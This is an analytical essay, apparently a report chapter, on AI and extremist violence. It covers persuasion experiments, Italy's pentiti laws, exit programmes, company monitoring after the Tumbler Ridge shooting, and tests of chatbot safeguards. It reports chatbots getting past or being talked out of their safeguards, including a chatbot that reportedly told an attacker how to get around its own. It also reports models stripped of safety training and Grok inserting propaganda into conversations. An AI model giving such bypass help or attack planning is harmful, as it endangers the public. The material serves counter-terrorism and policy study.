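*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, AI moved opinion by about 13 points, and elite competitive debaters moved it by about 8, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. AI's advantage came largely from the amount of information it could produce. When the researchers limited it to messages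 of human length, sent at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

In another of the experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This result comes closest to what a constituency does, because people gave money as well as changing their minds. But Save the Children is a respected charity and giving to it is legal, so the finding is better evidence that AI could collect money for a fake charity than that it could persuade people to fund killers.

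For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for their own purposes. One group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Over eight weeks, this shifted support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted support by 21 points.

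The hidden campaign failed mainly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40 per cent still never saw the subject mentioned. So the two studies are consistent. AI can be very persuasive once people are discussing a subject with it, but it is hard to bring the subject up without their noticing.

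This is mildly reassuring about small groups. A company that runs a popular chatbot can try to influence millions of existing users, whereas five extremists would first have to attract some. Most people who chose to talk to an extremist chatbot would already be sympathetic. But a group that small doesn't need to change public opinion, because fifty committed supporters would be plenty. We can't tell from an average taken over thousands of ordinary voters whether a chatbot could find and win over fifty unusual ones.

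Neither study tested support for violence. A person who hides a bomber risks prison, which is not a risk of changing one's mind about a basic income. They also did not test whether AI could win back supporters after an atrocity, or how months of conversation with an extremist chatbot would affect a lonely person.

Governments and charities can use the same methods. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The average effect was somewhat larger than that of the open conversation they tested themselves. A chatbot that answered the claim that the government had bombed Oklahoma City might have persuaded some Patriots to leave the movement earlier, if they had been willing to talk to it.

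### Grievances against AI

Anger at AI could give some extremists the base of support that nihilists lack. People may fear for their jobs, resent AI companies' power, or believe that the technology threatens everyone's life. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues say the episode illustrates a widely shared concern that AI companies could steer what millions of people believe.

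People can share a concern with extremists without supporting violence. SPLC's *Once Popular Patriot Leader John Trochmann Now Leads ‘Mail Order Militia’* reports that polls in the 1990s found most Americans thought the federal government posed an immediate danger to their freedoms. The Patriot movement still shrank by more than three-quarters in four years. People can also distrust an industry while relying on its products. In the 2026 experiment, participants came to trust the assistant they used more than they trusted AI in general, though they had volunteered to use it and earned money by doing so.

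The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company that tested products on animals, may be a better guide to how violence against AI companies would develop. A grievance against one industry sustained the campaign from 1999 to 2014. Activists combined lawful protest with threats, arson and attacks on the homes of people who did business with the company, and more than 250 firms cut their ties with it. The activists never used lethal force, partly because they saw themselves as part of a non-violent tradition.

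Most critics of AI would probably set a similar limit. Someone who campaigns against the technology to protect people's jobs or lives has an obvious reason to condemn the murder of an engineer. Lawful campaigners could refuse to shelter or praise an attacker, and might report a member who talked about violence. An attacker convinced that AI would soon kill everyone might ignore them, because he could believe that almost any act was justified to prevent it. But lawful campaigners would still be among the people most likely to meet him before he attacked, and a government that treated all of them as suspects would risk losing their warnings.

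## Would members still give up or fall out?

Lawful campaigners can also give a militant who is tired of violence another way to pursue his cause. Many groups have ended because their members returned to politics, and others have fallen apart because members wore out or quarrelled. Either can happen without the government finding every member, which matters when it can't identify them all. AI probably does little to change militants' political aims. It could do more to change how they depend on one another, and that dependence causes many of their quarrels.

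### Settlements and quiet returns to protest

A negotiated settlement is a bargain between organisations. In 1989 the Colombian guerrilla group M-19 reached one with the government, which offered it a role in forming a legal party and in discussions on a new constitution. M-19 had leaders who could make such a bargain and members who would follow them. Jones and Libicki note that a group may also settle because its circumstances have changed. The FMLN in El Salvador, for example, began to lose outside help when the Soviet Union collapsed.

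Militants can quietly return to protest without any agreement. The French group ATAG (the Totally Anti-War Group) briefly turned to terrorism over the American war in Afghanistan in 2001 and then stopped. In the 1980s an environmental group called the Peace Conquerors carried out several attacks in western Europe and Australia before its members went back to peaceful campaigning. Jones and Libicki think such people decide that violence does them more harm than good. That is plausible, but they offer no testimony from members of either group, who may have stopped because they were frightened or bored.

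AI could make such returns less common by making violence less of a sacrifice. Members of the old underground often gave up their jobs, families and real names. A man who prepares an attack from his bedroom with a chatbot's help can keep all of these until the day he acts, so he has less reason to give up. But he can also stop more easily, because he has no comrades to face. It is hard to know which effect is larger, since people who abandon a plan on their own seldom tell researchers about it.

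### Why some people are hard to bargain with

If a group wants a new policy or more power for its region, a government can give it part of what it wants. Paul Pillar, whom Jones and Libicki quote, argues that talks are less likely to succeed when the stakes are indivisible, meaning that neither side can get most of what it wants without depriving the other. The stakes in a social revolution are close to indivisible. *The Turner Diaries*, a novel that Jones and Libicki call a bedrock text for the American far right, opens with a declaration of war on "the System", and a government can't offer to abolish half of the system. Compromise is even harder with people who want society to collapse.

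Unconnected attackers, like any movement without leaders, have nobody who can promise a halt for the group. Even if one of them promised to stop, the attackers' anonymity would mean that officials could not tell after the next attack whether he had broken his promise or someone else had acted.

A single anonymous attacker can at least negotiate for himself. Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, killed three people with homemade bombs over 17 years. In 1995 he offered to stop killing if a leading newspaper published his essay against industrial society. The Washington Post published it that September. Kaczynski's brother recognised the ideas and phrasing and contacted the FBI. The concession ended the campaign by revealing his identity, so nobody learned whether he would have kept his word. If a chatbot had rewritten the essay, his brother might not have recognised it.

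Even when a government can't offer a cause anything, it may be able to make an offer to individual members. It can announce the offer publicly, without knowing who the members are or finding anyone to represent them.

### Italy's offer to its militants

Italy made such an offer to the left-wing militants of the 1970s and 1980s. The most violent of their groups, the Red Brigades, kidnapped the former prime minister Aldo Moro in March 1978 and killed him 55 days later. Within days of the kidnapping, the government promised shorter sentences to kidnappers who helped free their victim. On 11 December 1979 another group, Prima Linea, shot ten people in the legs at a business school in Turin. Four days later the government extended the offer to other terrorist crimes. *Le esperienze ed il metodo di contrasto al terrorismo di sinistra* (Spataro, 2023) and *The “Years of Lead” in Italy and Reward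 Models as Counterterrorism Measures* (Castronuovo, 2021) describe how the terms developed.

| Law | What a member had to do | What he received |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Help to free a kidnapped person | A much shorter sentence |
| 1979–80 | Break with the group, and either limit the harm or help to find decisive evidence against accomplices | 12 to 20 years instead of life; other terms cut by a third to a half |
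| 1982 | Leave the group, confess in full and help to limit or prevent harm | 15 to 21 years instead of life; other terms cut by a third; more for those who informed |
| 1987 | Admit past acts, behave accordingly and renounce violence, without having to inform | A lighter sentence, for crimes committed before 1984 |

The 1982 law also let some members escape punishment altogether. According to Donini, Bin and Diamanti in *Preventing International Terrorism*, they had to have left the organisation or surrendered, told the authorities everything they knew about it, and taken no part in its attacks. Italians called those who accepted such offers *pentiti*, or penitents, but Castronuovo points out that the laws did not use the word or require remorse.

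Spataro, who prosecuted many of these cases, was questioning a prisoner named Carlo Fioroni when news of the December 1979 decree arrived. He calls Fioroni the first former terrorist to collaborate, so at least one person had started talking before the general offer existed. Many more talked after it, including Patrizio Peci, a Red Brigades leader arrested in Turin, who described the organisation in detail. His disclosures led to almost daily police sweeps across northern Italy in April 1980, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Italian police crackdown scores major blow against Red Brigades*.

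Investigators were ready to use what the prisoners told them. Since 1978, some 20 to 25 magistrates had been meeting on their own initiative to share evidence. When a prisoner talked, the magistrates circulated the transcript immediately and agreed when to carry out searches and arrests.

In 1981 the Red Brigades kidnapped and murdered Peci's brother Roberto, which an Italian Senate document called a bloody warning to anyone who wanted to cooperate. Satta concludes in *The incentive-led antiterrorism legislation in Italy* that such violence failed to deter people from accepting the offer.

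By September 1983, terrorism in Italy had almost stopped, according to a CIA assessment. The CIA credited the temporary law with about 300 confessions and leads. About 1,500 militants had been convicted or were awaiting trial, and between 80 and 225 of the most committed were still free. Jones and Libicki report that 389 people had "repented" by 1989, but that figure is probably a few years older than they say, because the book they cite came out in 1987.

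Spataro calls the 1979 decree decisive, but he had built cases on it. Satta describes the laws as one of several factors. A new special police unit began work in August 1978. That year the government also required owners to report new tenants to the police. Spataro later learned that this had caused panic in Prima Linea and the Red Brigades, which abandoned many of their flats. The unrest that had drawn young people to the far left was fading too. Moss's *Italian Political Violence 1969–1988* dates a clear decline in industrial disputes to the years after 1978.

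The offer explains why so many prisoners gave up their comrades, which these other changes don't. But it couldn't help the police much until they had arrested some members, and it then made each arrest more useful.

### Was the offer fair?

Critics called the policy a "soft inquisition" and a trade in indulgences. They objected that a leader could earn a larger reduction than a minor member because he had more to tell. Italian courts partly corrected this. Donini and colleagues cite rulings that a defendant who knew little could still qualify if he told all he knew. That helped minor members but did not satisfy people who thought a murderer should not gain from having been important.

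A prisoner who can shorten his sentence by accusing others has a reason to lie. Spataro replies that collaborators had to repeat their accusations in open court, where lawyers for the accused could cross-examine them. The courts could also reopen a collaborator's sentence if he turned out to have lied or held something back. These safeguards are substantial, but they might not catch a false detail about a real conspiracy.

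By 1987 the government's aim had shifted from breaking up the groups to bringing former members back into society. The 1987 law is the more useful model for dealing with a lone plotter, who has no accomplices to name and so would have little to offer under the earlier terms. A similar law could reward him for confessing and handing over his materials before he hurt anyone. The reward would have to be generous, or he might prefer to throw everything away and say nothing.

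Evidence from elsewhere offers some support for rewards. Berry reports that Laura Dugan and Erica Chenoweth, who studied Israel, argue that rewarding militants for abstaining from violence tends to work better than punishing them for using it. Italy has made little use of its own laws on reducing sentences in jihadist cases. Donini and colleagues knew of no case in which these laws had reduced a jihadist's sentence, although three former jihadists had given information that helped the authorities identify recruitment cells.

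### Shapiro's dilemma

Groups also fall apart without any offer from the state. In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro traces much of their trouble to a conflict between control and secrecy. Leaders want members to attack the right targets and spend money as instructed. Members may want more violence than their leaders think wise, or may keep some of the money. To prevent this, leaders have to send orders and ask for reports and receipts, any of which the police might intercept. Communicating less makes the group safer but gives leaders less control over it.

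Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote to a colleague in Yemen to ask why he had bought a new fax machine. The message survived on a computer that an American journalist bought in Kabul in 2001.

This dilemma is much milder in a group of five, whose members can talk face to face, and a lone actor has nobody to control. If AI lets a leader work with fewer people, he can avoid much of the problem. Software that translates or writes code in place of a member won't steal the group's money, argue about targets or offer evidence in return for a shorter prison sentence.

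The leader still has to supervise the software. It may refuse a request, or make a mistake that he lacks the knowledge to notice. When he tries to correct it, he adds to the records that a company may hold or the police may find on his computer. He no longer has to worry about a dishonest treasurer, but these records may be better evidence against him than the treasurer could have given.

### Fatigue and quarrels

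Militants who use AI can still grow tired of the life. Hans-Joachim Klein, a West German militant, helped take oil ministers hostage in Vienna in 1975. Jones and Libicki recount that the experience convinced him to leave the underground. He was tired of hiding and had come to see the beliefs of those around him as callous about human life.

*Why They Leave* (Mary Beth Altier and colleagues, 2017) analysed 87 autobiographical accounts by former members of terrorist groups. They attributed leaving to disappointment with the group's strategy or actions, disagreements with other members, dislike of their daily tasks, and burnout more often than to a loss of belief in the cause. People who write memoirs are not typical, and they have had years to revise their explanations. But the finding suggests that many militants give up while they still hold extreme views.

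Several of these complaints are about other people or dull work. A person working alone with AI has no leader to resent and fewer tedious jobs to do, so he has fewer of the usual reasons to quit. But he also lacks the ties to comrades that keep some members from leaving. Moss describes the camaraderie that shared risks created in the "defence squads" of the Italian far left. A member who left such a group might lose most of his friends. A person working alone can quit without that loss, and although a chatbot may encourage him to continue, he has no obligation to it.

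Quarrels over tactics can also split a group. Killing Moro gained the Red Brigades nothing and caused dissent among members, according to the Jesuit magazine America. Valerio Morucci and Adriana Faranda, who had opposed the killing, left in early 1979 and formed another armed group. The police arrested them within months.

In a group of three, a quarrel like that would often have ended the campaign, because anyone who wanted to continue would have lost the others' skills. AI could now replace some of those skills, so one member might carry on alone. But the two who left would know his plans and have a strong reason to report him before an attack led the police to them as well.

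### Programmes that help people leave

Several countries run programmes for people who want to leave extremist movements. Norway started one for young neo-Nazis in 1997, and Sweden and Germany followed. Staff, some of them former extremists, help participants find work or a new home, protect themselves from old comrades and talk through what they believed.

The effect of exit programmes is hard to judge. EXIT-Deutschland, the best-known German programme, reports that it has helped more than 500 people and that only about 3 per cent returned to extremism. But people usually contact it because they already want to leave, and many might have managed without help. To measure the programme's effect, researchers would need to compare participants with similar people who did not take part.

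*Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (David Webber, Arie Kruglanski and colleagues, 2018) came closer to such a comparison. It followed detained former members of the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army that the Sri Lankan government had defeated in 2009. Over a year, those who went through a full rehabilitation programme became less extreme in their views than those who received minimal treatment. However, the study measured attitudes, and its participants had no army left to rejoin. A lone extremist with AI, by contrast, can start again without anyone taking him back.

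An extremist who acts alone may also be harder to reach. Group members often know somebody who has left and may hear about a programme from that person, while he has to learn of one from a relative, a teacher or a website. If he does make contact, the staff have fewer practical problems to solve, because no former comrades are looking for him.

### Can AI talk people out of extreme beliefs?

AI might reach some people who would never contact a programme. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2024) describes an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, then had three rounds of conversation with an AI model, which argued against the theory with some participants and discussed an unrelated subject with others. Arguing against the theory reduced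 belief in it by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged one misleading and none false.

Later experiments help explain the result. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants they were talking to a human expert and others they were talking to an AI. The conversations reduced belief about equally in both groups, so people were not simply deferring to a machine they thought was neutral. In another follow-up, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the conversations stopped working when the model could not use facts and evidence.

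The same ability can spread false beliefs. In experiments published in 2026, Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the model argued for the theory, it raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against the theory. A further conversation correcting the false claims reversed the increase, but an extremist who has chosen a chatbot because it agrees with him is unlikely to ask for a correction.

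None of these experiments measured violence. The participants were paid volunteers, and few people who believe a conspiracy theory ever attack anyone. A 20 per cent fall in belief also leaves most believers still believing. If militants mostly leave for other reasons, as Altier's findings suggest, correcting their false beliefs may not change what they do. Correction might matter much more for someone whose plan rests on a specific false claim, such as that the government staged a massacre.

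A direct test would be almost impossible. Suppose one in 10,000 users of an extremist forum would attack somebody within a year. If researchers gave 10,000 of them a conversation with AI and compared them with 10,000 others, the comparison group would be expected to commit about one attack. Even if the conversations prevented every attack, researchers couldn't distinguish that result from luck. They would have to measure more common outcomes, such as leaving the forum or contacting an exit programme.

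An exit programme has to wait for a lone extremist to get in touch, but a chatbot he already uses could suggest the programme when he first mentions a doubt.

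## Can AI companies and suppliers detect what informants miss?

An extremist who replaces accomplices with a hosted AI model, one that runs on a company's computers, has no comrade who might inform on him, but he leaves a written record that the company can read. An accomplice who translated a leaflet or rented a van might know only one part of the plan, while the company may have a dated record of most of it. If the plan requires chemicals or biological material, a supplier will also have a record of the order. These records can help prevent an attack only if somebody recognises what they mean in time.

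### How companies watch their users

OpenAI said in August 2025 that its software scans conversations for signs that a user plans to hurt other people and sends the suspicious ones to a small team of reviewers, who can close the account. If the reviewers think somebody faces an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may tell the police. OpenAI said it was not reporting users who threatened only themselves, out of respect for their privacy. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a policy of keeping conversations that break its rules for up to two years, so investigators may be able to recover them after the user has deleted his own copy.

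The companies also publish reports on misuse they have caught. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Its staff noticed the operation in mid-September, spent ten days working out its extent, closed the accounts and warned the victims and the authorities. In September 2026 the company disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

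These cases show that monitoring can work, but not how often it does, because a company can't report the misuse it missed. The hackers were also easier to notice than most extremists would be. They made thousands of requests, sometimes several a second, whereas someone planning a knife attack might ask thirty questions in a year.

The law mostly lets companies decide whether to call the police. A US statute allows but does not require a communications provider to hand over messages without a warrant if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life. It is unclear whether that rule covers private conversations with a chatbot. The act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users.

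### The account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. DW reports that she then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 other people were hurt. Whether or not the shooting counts as terrorism, it is the most informative case of what a company does when its software flags a future attacker.

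In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote that the company's software had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers considered telling the police, O'Leary wrote, but the company closed the account without doing so because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to contact the Canadian police. Edelson is a law firm that sues technology companies, so it has an interest in this version, but OpenAI has confirmed parts of it.

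An imminence test is badly suited to someone who is months away from attacking. As far as anyone knows, she posed no imminent threat in June, but a report then would have given the police eight months to visit her, talk to her family and check whether she had access to guns. Nobody can say whether the police would have found grounds to do more.

Closing the account also had drawbacks. She learned from it that OpenAI had noticed her, and the company could no longer see what she was asking. She used a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. Governments face a similar choice between removing a militant planner and continuing to watch him, but they can both watch and arrest him. A company that closes an account and tells nobody stops watching the user without helping the police make an arrest.

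O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for reporting users more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported, and specialists in mental health and behaviour help with hard cases. OpenAI would have reported the June account under these criteria. O'Leary dates the work on them to "several months ago", which suggests that it began before the shooting. If so, the company apparently did not recheck accounts it had already closed. OpenAI also promised direct contacts for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of its software's sensitivity.

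OpenAI promised these changes but had no legal duty to make them. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient". In September 2026 the province sued OpenAI in California. The province alleges that the company never delivered the reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). No court has ruled on this claim.

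Later that month an American journalist published some of the attacker's conversations. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the chatbot had told her how to get around its safeguards. OpenAI is contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (paNOW, 2026). Until more of the record is public, outsiders can't judge how alarming the June messages looked at the time.

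### How often do safeguards fail?

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, four of the most popular chatbots. Investigators randomly assigned each one a scenario, either a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four produced a plan in under 12 hours. GAO judged the plans feasible after research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. The information was not new, but GAO says the chatbots assembled in hours what might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

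In every test the investigators triggered safeguards. The chatbot refused or removed material, or the company suspended an account. The investigators got past these obstacles each time, so refusals can't be relied on to stop an extremist. But an extremist who behaved like the investigators would have left several warnings in the company's records before he got his plan, giving the company a chance to detect him.

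GAO ran each test only once, so its results don't give a failure rate. It did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan. It had no comparison group using a search engine, and nobody tried to carry out a plan. The companies told GAO they had since strengthened their safeguards.

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, has tested many more models. News reports have given very different failure rates from its tests, mainly because some are percentages of answers and others are percentages of models.

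| Test | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026, 27 models | Answers that gave usable help | About a third |
| July 2026, 27 models | Answers that refused completely | 57% |
| July 2026, 27 models | Models with at least one answer on especially dangerous weapons that went beyond public sources | 15 of 27 (56%) |
| October 2026, over 130 models | Models that failed | Three in five |

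The July figures come from Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) and a longer article on the same pilot, *Guardrails Under Test*. Researchers asked single questions with no follow-up and graded nearly 2,500 answers, about 90 for each model. Another 15 per cent of the answers began with a refusal but then supplied the content. Models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but were much less consistent on other subjects. When the researchers reworded requests without changing their technical content, the share of answers that complied rose from 17 to 42 per cent.

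In October a model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject", according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model could refuse 299 of 300 requests and still fail. This standard is sensible if a single answer could contribute to a massacre, but it is a poor guide to how a typical request would turn out. A count of models in July, shown in the third row of the table, had already given a result close to October's, although the criteria differed.

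Neither figure measures an extremist's chance of getting help. In July, 23 of the 27 models were open-weight, while most people use hosted ones. A real user would also keep trying after a refusal, so the results may understate what he could obtain. The researchers compared the models' answers with ordinary web search results, which makes their claim of uplift stronger than GAO's, but someone with a better answer would still have much to do before completing an attack.

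### Models without a company behind them

Once someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, no company can read the conversations, and there is no account to close. The maker can't withdraw the downloaded copies or fix weaknesses in them. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before release, but users can remove that training. In July, Tech Against Terrorism tested two models with the training removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. In October, every model with the training removed failed, and the score of one of Meta's models fell from 97 to about 3, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026).

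AI models stripped of their safeguards are easy to find. The Express Tribune reports that Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories advertising them on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing such models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a narrower count of more than 6,500 in July that were labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Tech Against Terrorism found only one chatbot made by extremists and no other evidence that militants were using the models it tested. That is mildly reassuring, although private use would leave little evidence.

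Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind in early December and the best American one 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the general gap at about four months. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a similar gap on separate tasks, but a gap of nearly seven months on simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure with a newer model.

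If those gaps apply to planning as well, the best models free to download at the end of 2026 are about as capable as the hosted models that produced GAO's attack plans in the spring. This is an inference, because the gaps come from general tests and hacking tests. If it is right, a company's improvements to its safeguards would protect the public from a given level of ability for well under a year.

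However, running the best open-weight models privately is difficult. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, and needs far more computing power than anyone has at home. An extremist could run a smaller, weaker model himself or rent access to a large one from a hosting company. Renting would create new records, though a small hosting company may never look at them. *Guardrails Under Test* warns that somebody could offer a large stripped model as a service from a country with lax laws. Price would not stop many people. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with a leading hosted model and $1.19 with a Chinese open-weight one.

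Many plotters would not take the trouble to avoid monitoring. Only about a quarter of the lone actors whom Schuurman and colleagues studied took any steps to keep their plots secret, and most known plotters who used AI chose ordinary commercial chatbots. Monitoring hosted models could therefore catch careless plotters for years, even if the most disciplined ones have moved elsewhere.

### A hundred thousand false alarms

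Even a very accurate detector would mostly flag harmless people, because so few users are planning an attack. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning attacks. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of everyone else would flag 900 planners and about 100,000 harmless people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

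If *p* is the share of users who are planners, *s* the share of planners the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless users it flags, the share of flags that are correct is *sp*/(*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Here *p* is one in a million, so most flags will be wrong unless *f* is also tiny. Cutting *f* to a tenth of its original value would still leave 10,000 false alarms, and only about 8 per cent of flags would be correct. If there were 100 planners instead of 1,000, fewer than one in a thousand of the original detector's flags would be correct.

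Sending every flag to the police would be impractical. At ten hours per case, 100,900 flags would take about a million hours, or a year's full-time work for some 600 officers. Human reviewers at the company can greatly reduce that workload. If they passed on 80 per cent of the real planners and dismissed 99 per cent of the harmless people, the police would receive 720 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones. Ten officers could investigate all of these in a year. To review every flag at 20 minutes each, the company would need roughly 20 reviewers, which a large company can afford.

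The drawback is that 280 of the 1,000 planners now get through, because the software misses 100 and reviewers dismiss 180. Like those 180, the attacker in Tumbler Ridge was flagged by software and then dismissed by reviewers. "Not credible" is nearly always the right answer in that job, so reviewers can easily give it out of habit when it is wrong. OpenAI's looser criteria should reduce such mistakes, but OpenAI will also report more harmless people to the police.

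These invented numbers may overstate how well the detector would work. They are based on only one check of each user. If the software wrongly flagged the same share of users every month, and different people each time, it would produce over a million false alarms a year. Planners who know about the software may also disguise their questions, which would lower the share of planners it catches.

Each false alarm means that a stranger has read someone's private conversation. Novelists, students, frightened teenagers and people troubled by violent thoughts they would never act on will be overrepresented among those wrongly flagged. A police visit may humiliate them, and it may be dangerous in a country where officers and residents both carry guns. Users who learn of such visits may stop confiding in chatbots, including those who might have followed a suggestion to see a doctor. In doubtful cases,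 instead of alerting the police, the company can have its chatbot withhold help with the plan and suggest a helpline, and have a reviewer look again a week later.

### Chemicals, DNA and laboratories

Suppliers of dangerous materials have far fewer people to monitor. Suppose that 10 of the 100,000 people who buy a certain chemical intend to build a bomb. A detector with the same error rates as before would catch nine of them and wrongly flag about ten other buyers, so nearly half of its flags would be correct. No shop can judge customers that accurately, since a purchase reveals less than a conversation. The example shows only how much more reliable flags become when planners make up a larger share of the people monitored.

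The European Union regulates explosive precursors, the ordinary chemicals used in homemade bombs, more strictly than the United States does. Since February 2021, EU law has barred sellers from supplying the most dangerous of them to the public above set concentrations, except to licence holders in countries that issue licences. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Britain has a similar licensing system. The United States regulates explosives themselves but has no comparable national limit on shop sales of most precursors. Its main programme for protecting dangerous chemicals covered industrial sites, and Congress let it lapse in July 2023.

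Businesses and farmers need many of these chemicals, so the rules let them buy what the public can't. Before his attacks in Norway in 2011, Anders Breivik set up a farming company and bought fertiliser through it. Norwegian customs officers had given the security police a list of people who had bought chemicals from a Polish firm, which included his name, but nobody followed it up in time. His purchase was small and probably looked like all the others on the list, and reviewers at AI companies face the same problem.

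For biological weapons, the nearest equivalent is the company that makes DNA to order. A careful supplier compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Much of this screening is voluntary. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have agreed to screen, says they account for about 80 per cent of world capacity, so an extremist would look for a supplier outside it.

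A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover people spending their own money. In May 2025 an executive order directed officials to revise or replace it. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025.

Suppliers' screening also misses some orders it should catch. In a test, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered harmless fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. A supplier can lawfully fill such an order for a customer it trusts, so some of the 36 may have made a defensible decision, but it is unlikely that all of them did. AI can make screening harder by redesigning a known toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere showed in 2025 that screening software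 missed many of these redesigned sequences. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of those most likely to work.

Fewer rules cover contract laboratories, which run experiments for paying customers. Some of these laboratories take instructions entirely online. Many know their clients well, but they have no common standard for checking new ones. This gap may matter more as AI improves, because contract laboratories have the equipment and practical skill that a chatbot can't give a novice.

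These controls protect mainly against the attacks that could kill the most people. None of them affects an attacker who uses a knife, a car or a legally owned gun.

### Surveillance by the state

Police can also use AI to translate seized messages, sort tips and search millions of photographs for a face. Daniela Klette, a suspected member of the Red Army Faction, a West German militant group, had been in hiding for more than thirty years when police arrested her in Berlin in February 2024. Some months earlier, a journalist had used a commercial face-search program to find recent pictures of her in about half an hour. Police said the arrest followed a separate tip, but the search showed how hard it has become for a known fugitive to stay hidden. Such a search would not have helped police find someone who had never attracted attention.

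Collecting information about everybody has a weaker record. In 2014, a government oversight board found no case in which the US National Security Agency's years of collecting Americans' telephone records had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation of a threat to the United States. This fits Dahl's finding that the authorities usually stopped plots through precise information about a particular plot. AI could make large collections more useful by finding patterns that human analysts missed. But real planners would be rare in those collections, as they are among the chatbot company's users, and the data would reveal less about them.

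Civil-liberties groups object that scanning private conversations treats everyone as a suspect. People tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or a diary. Supporters reply that doctors' confidentiality also has limits. In 1976 California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens a particular person may have to protect the intended victim, and many other states adopted similar rules. The comparison supports reporting specific threats, but it is less convincing as a defence of scanning, because a therapist already knows the patient and does not have to search a billion strangers' conversations for threats.

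A second objection is that governments will target protesters with a system built to stop massacres. The Justice Department made eco-activists its top domestic terrorism concern in years when al-Qaeda was killing thousands, which suggests that the worry has some basis. Democracies can limit reports to threats to life, require a warrant for anything further, and make companies publish how many users they report and how many of the reports prove correct. An authoritarian government would ignore such limits, and a company operating there may have to choose between reporting dissidents and leaving the country.

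American law also discourages the government from forcing companies to search their users' conversations. The constitutional ban on unreasonable searches binds the government and not private companies, but if the government forced a company to search, a court might treat the company as the government's agent and throw out the evidence. For images of child abuse, Congress has avoided this problem by requiring companies to report what they find but not to look for it. A similar duty to report credible threats to life would have covered the June account in the Tumbler Ridge case only if the law had defined "credible" more broadly than OpenAI did.

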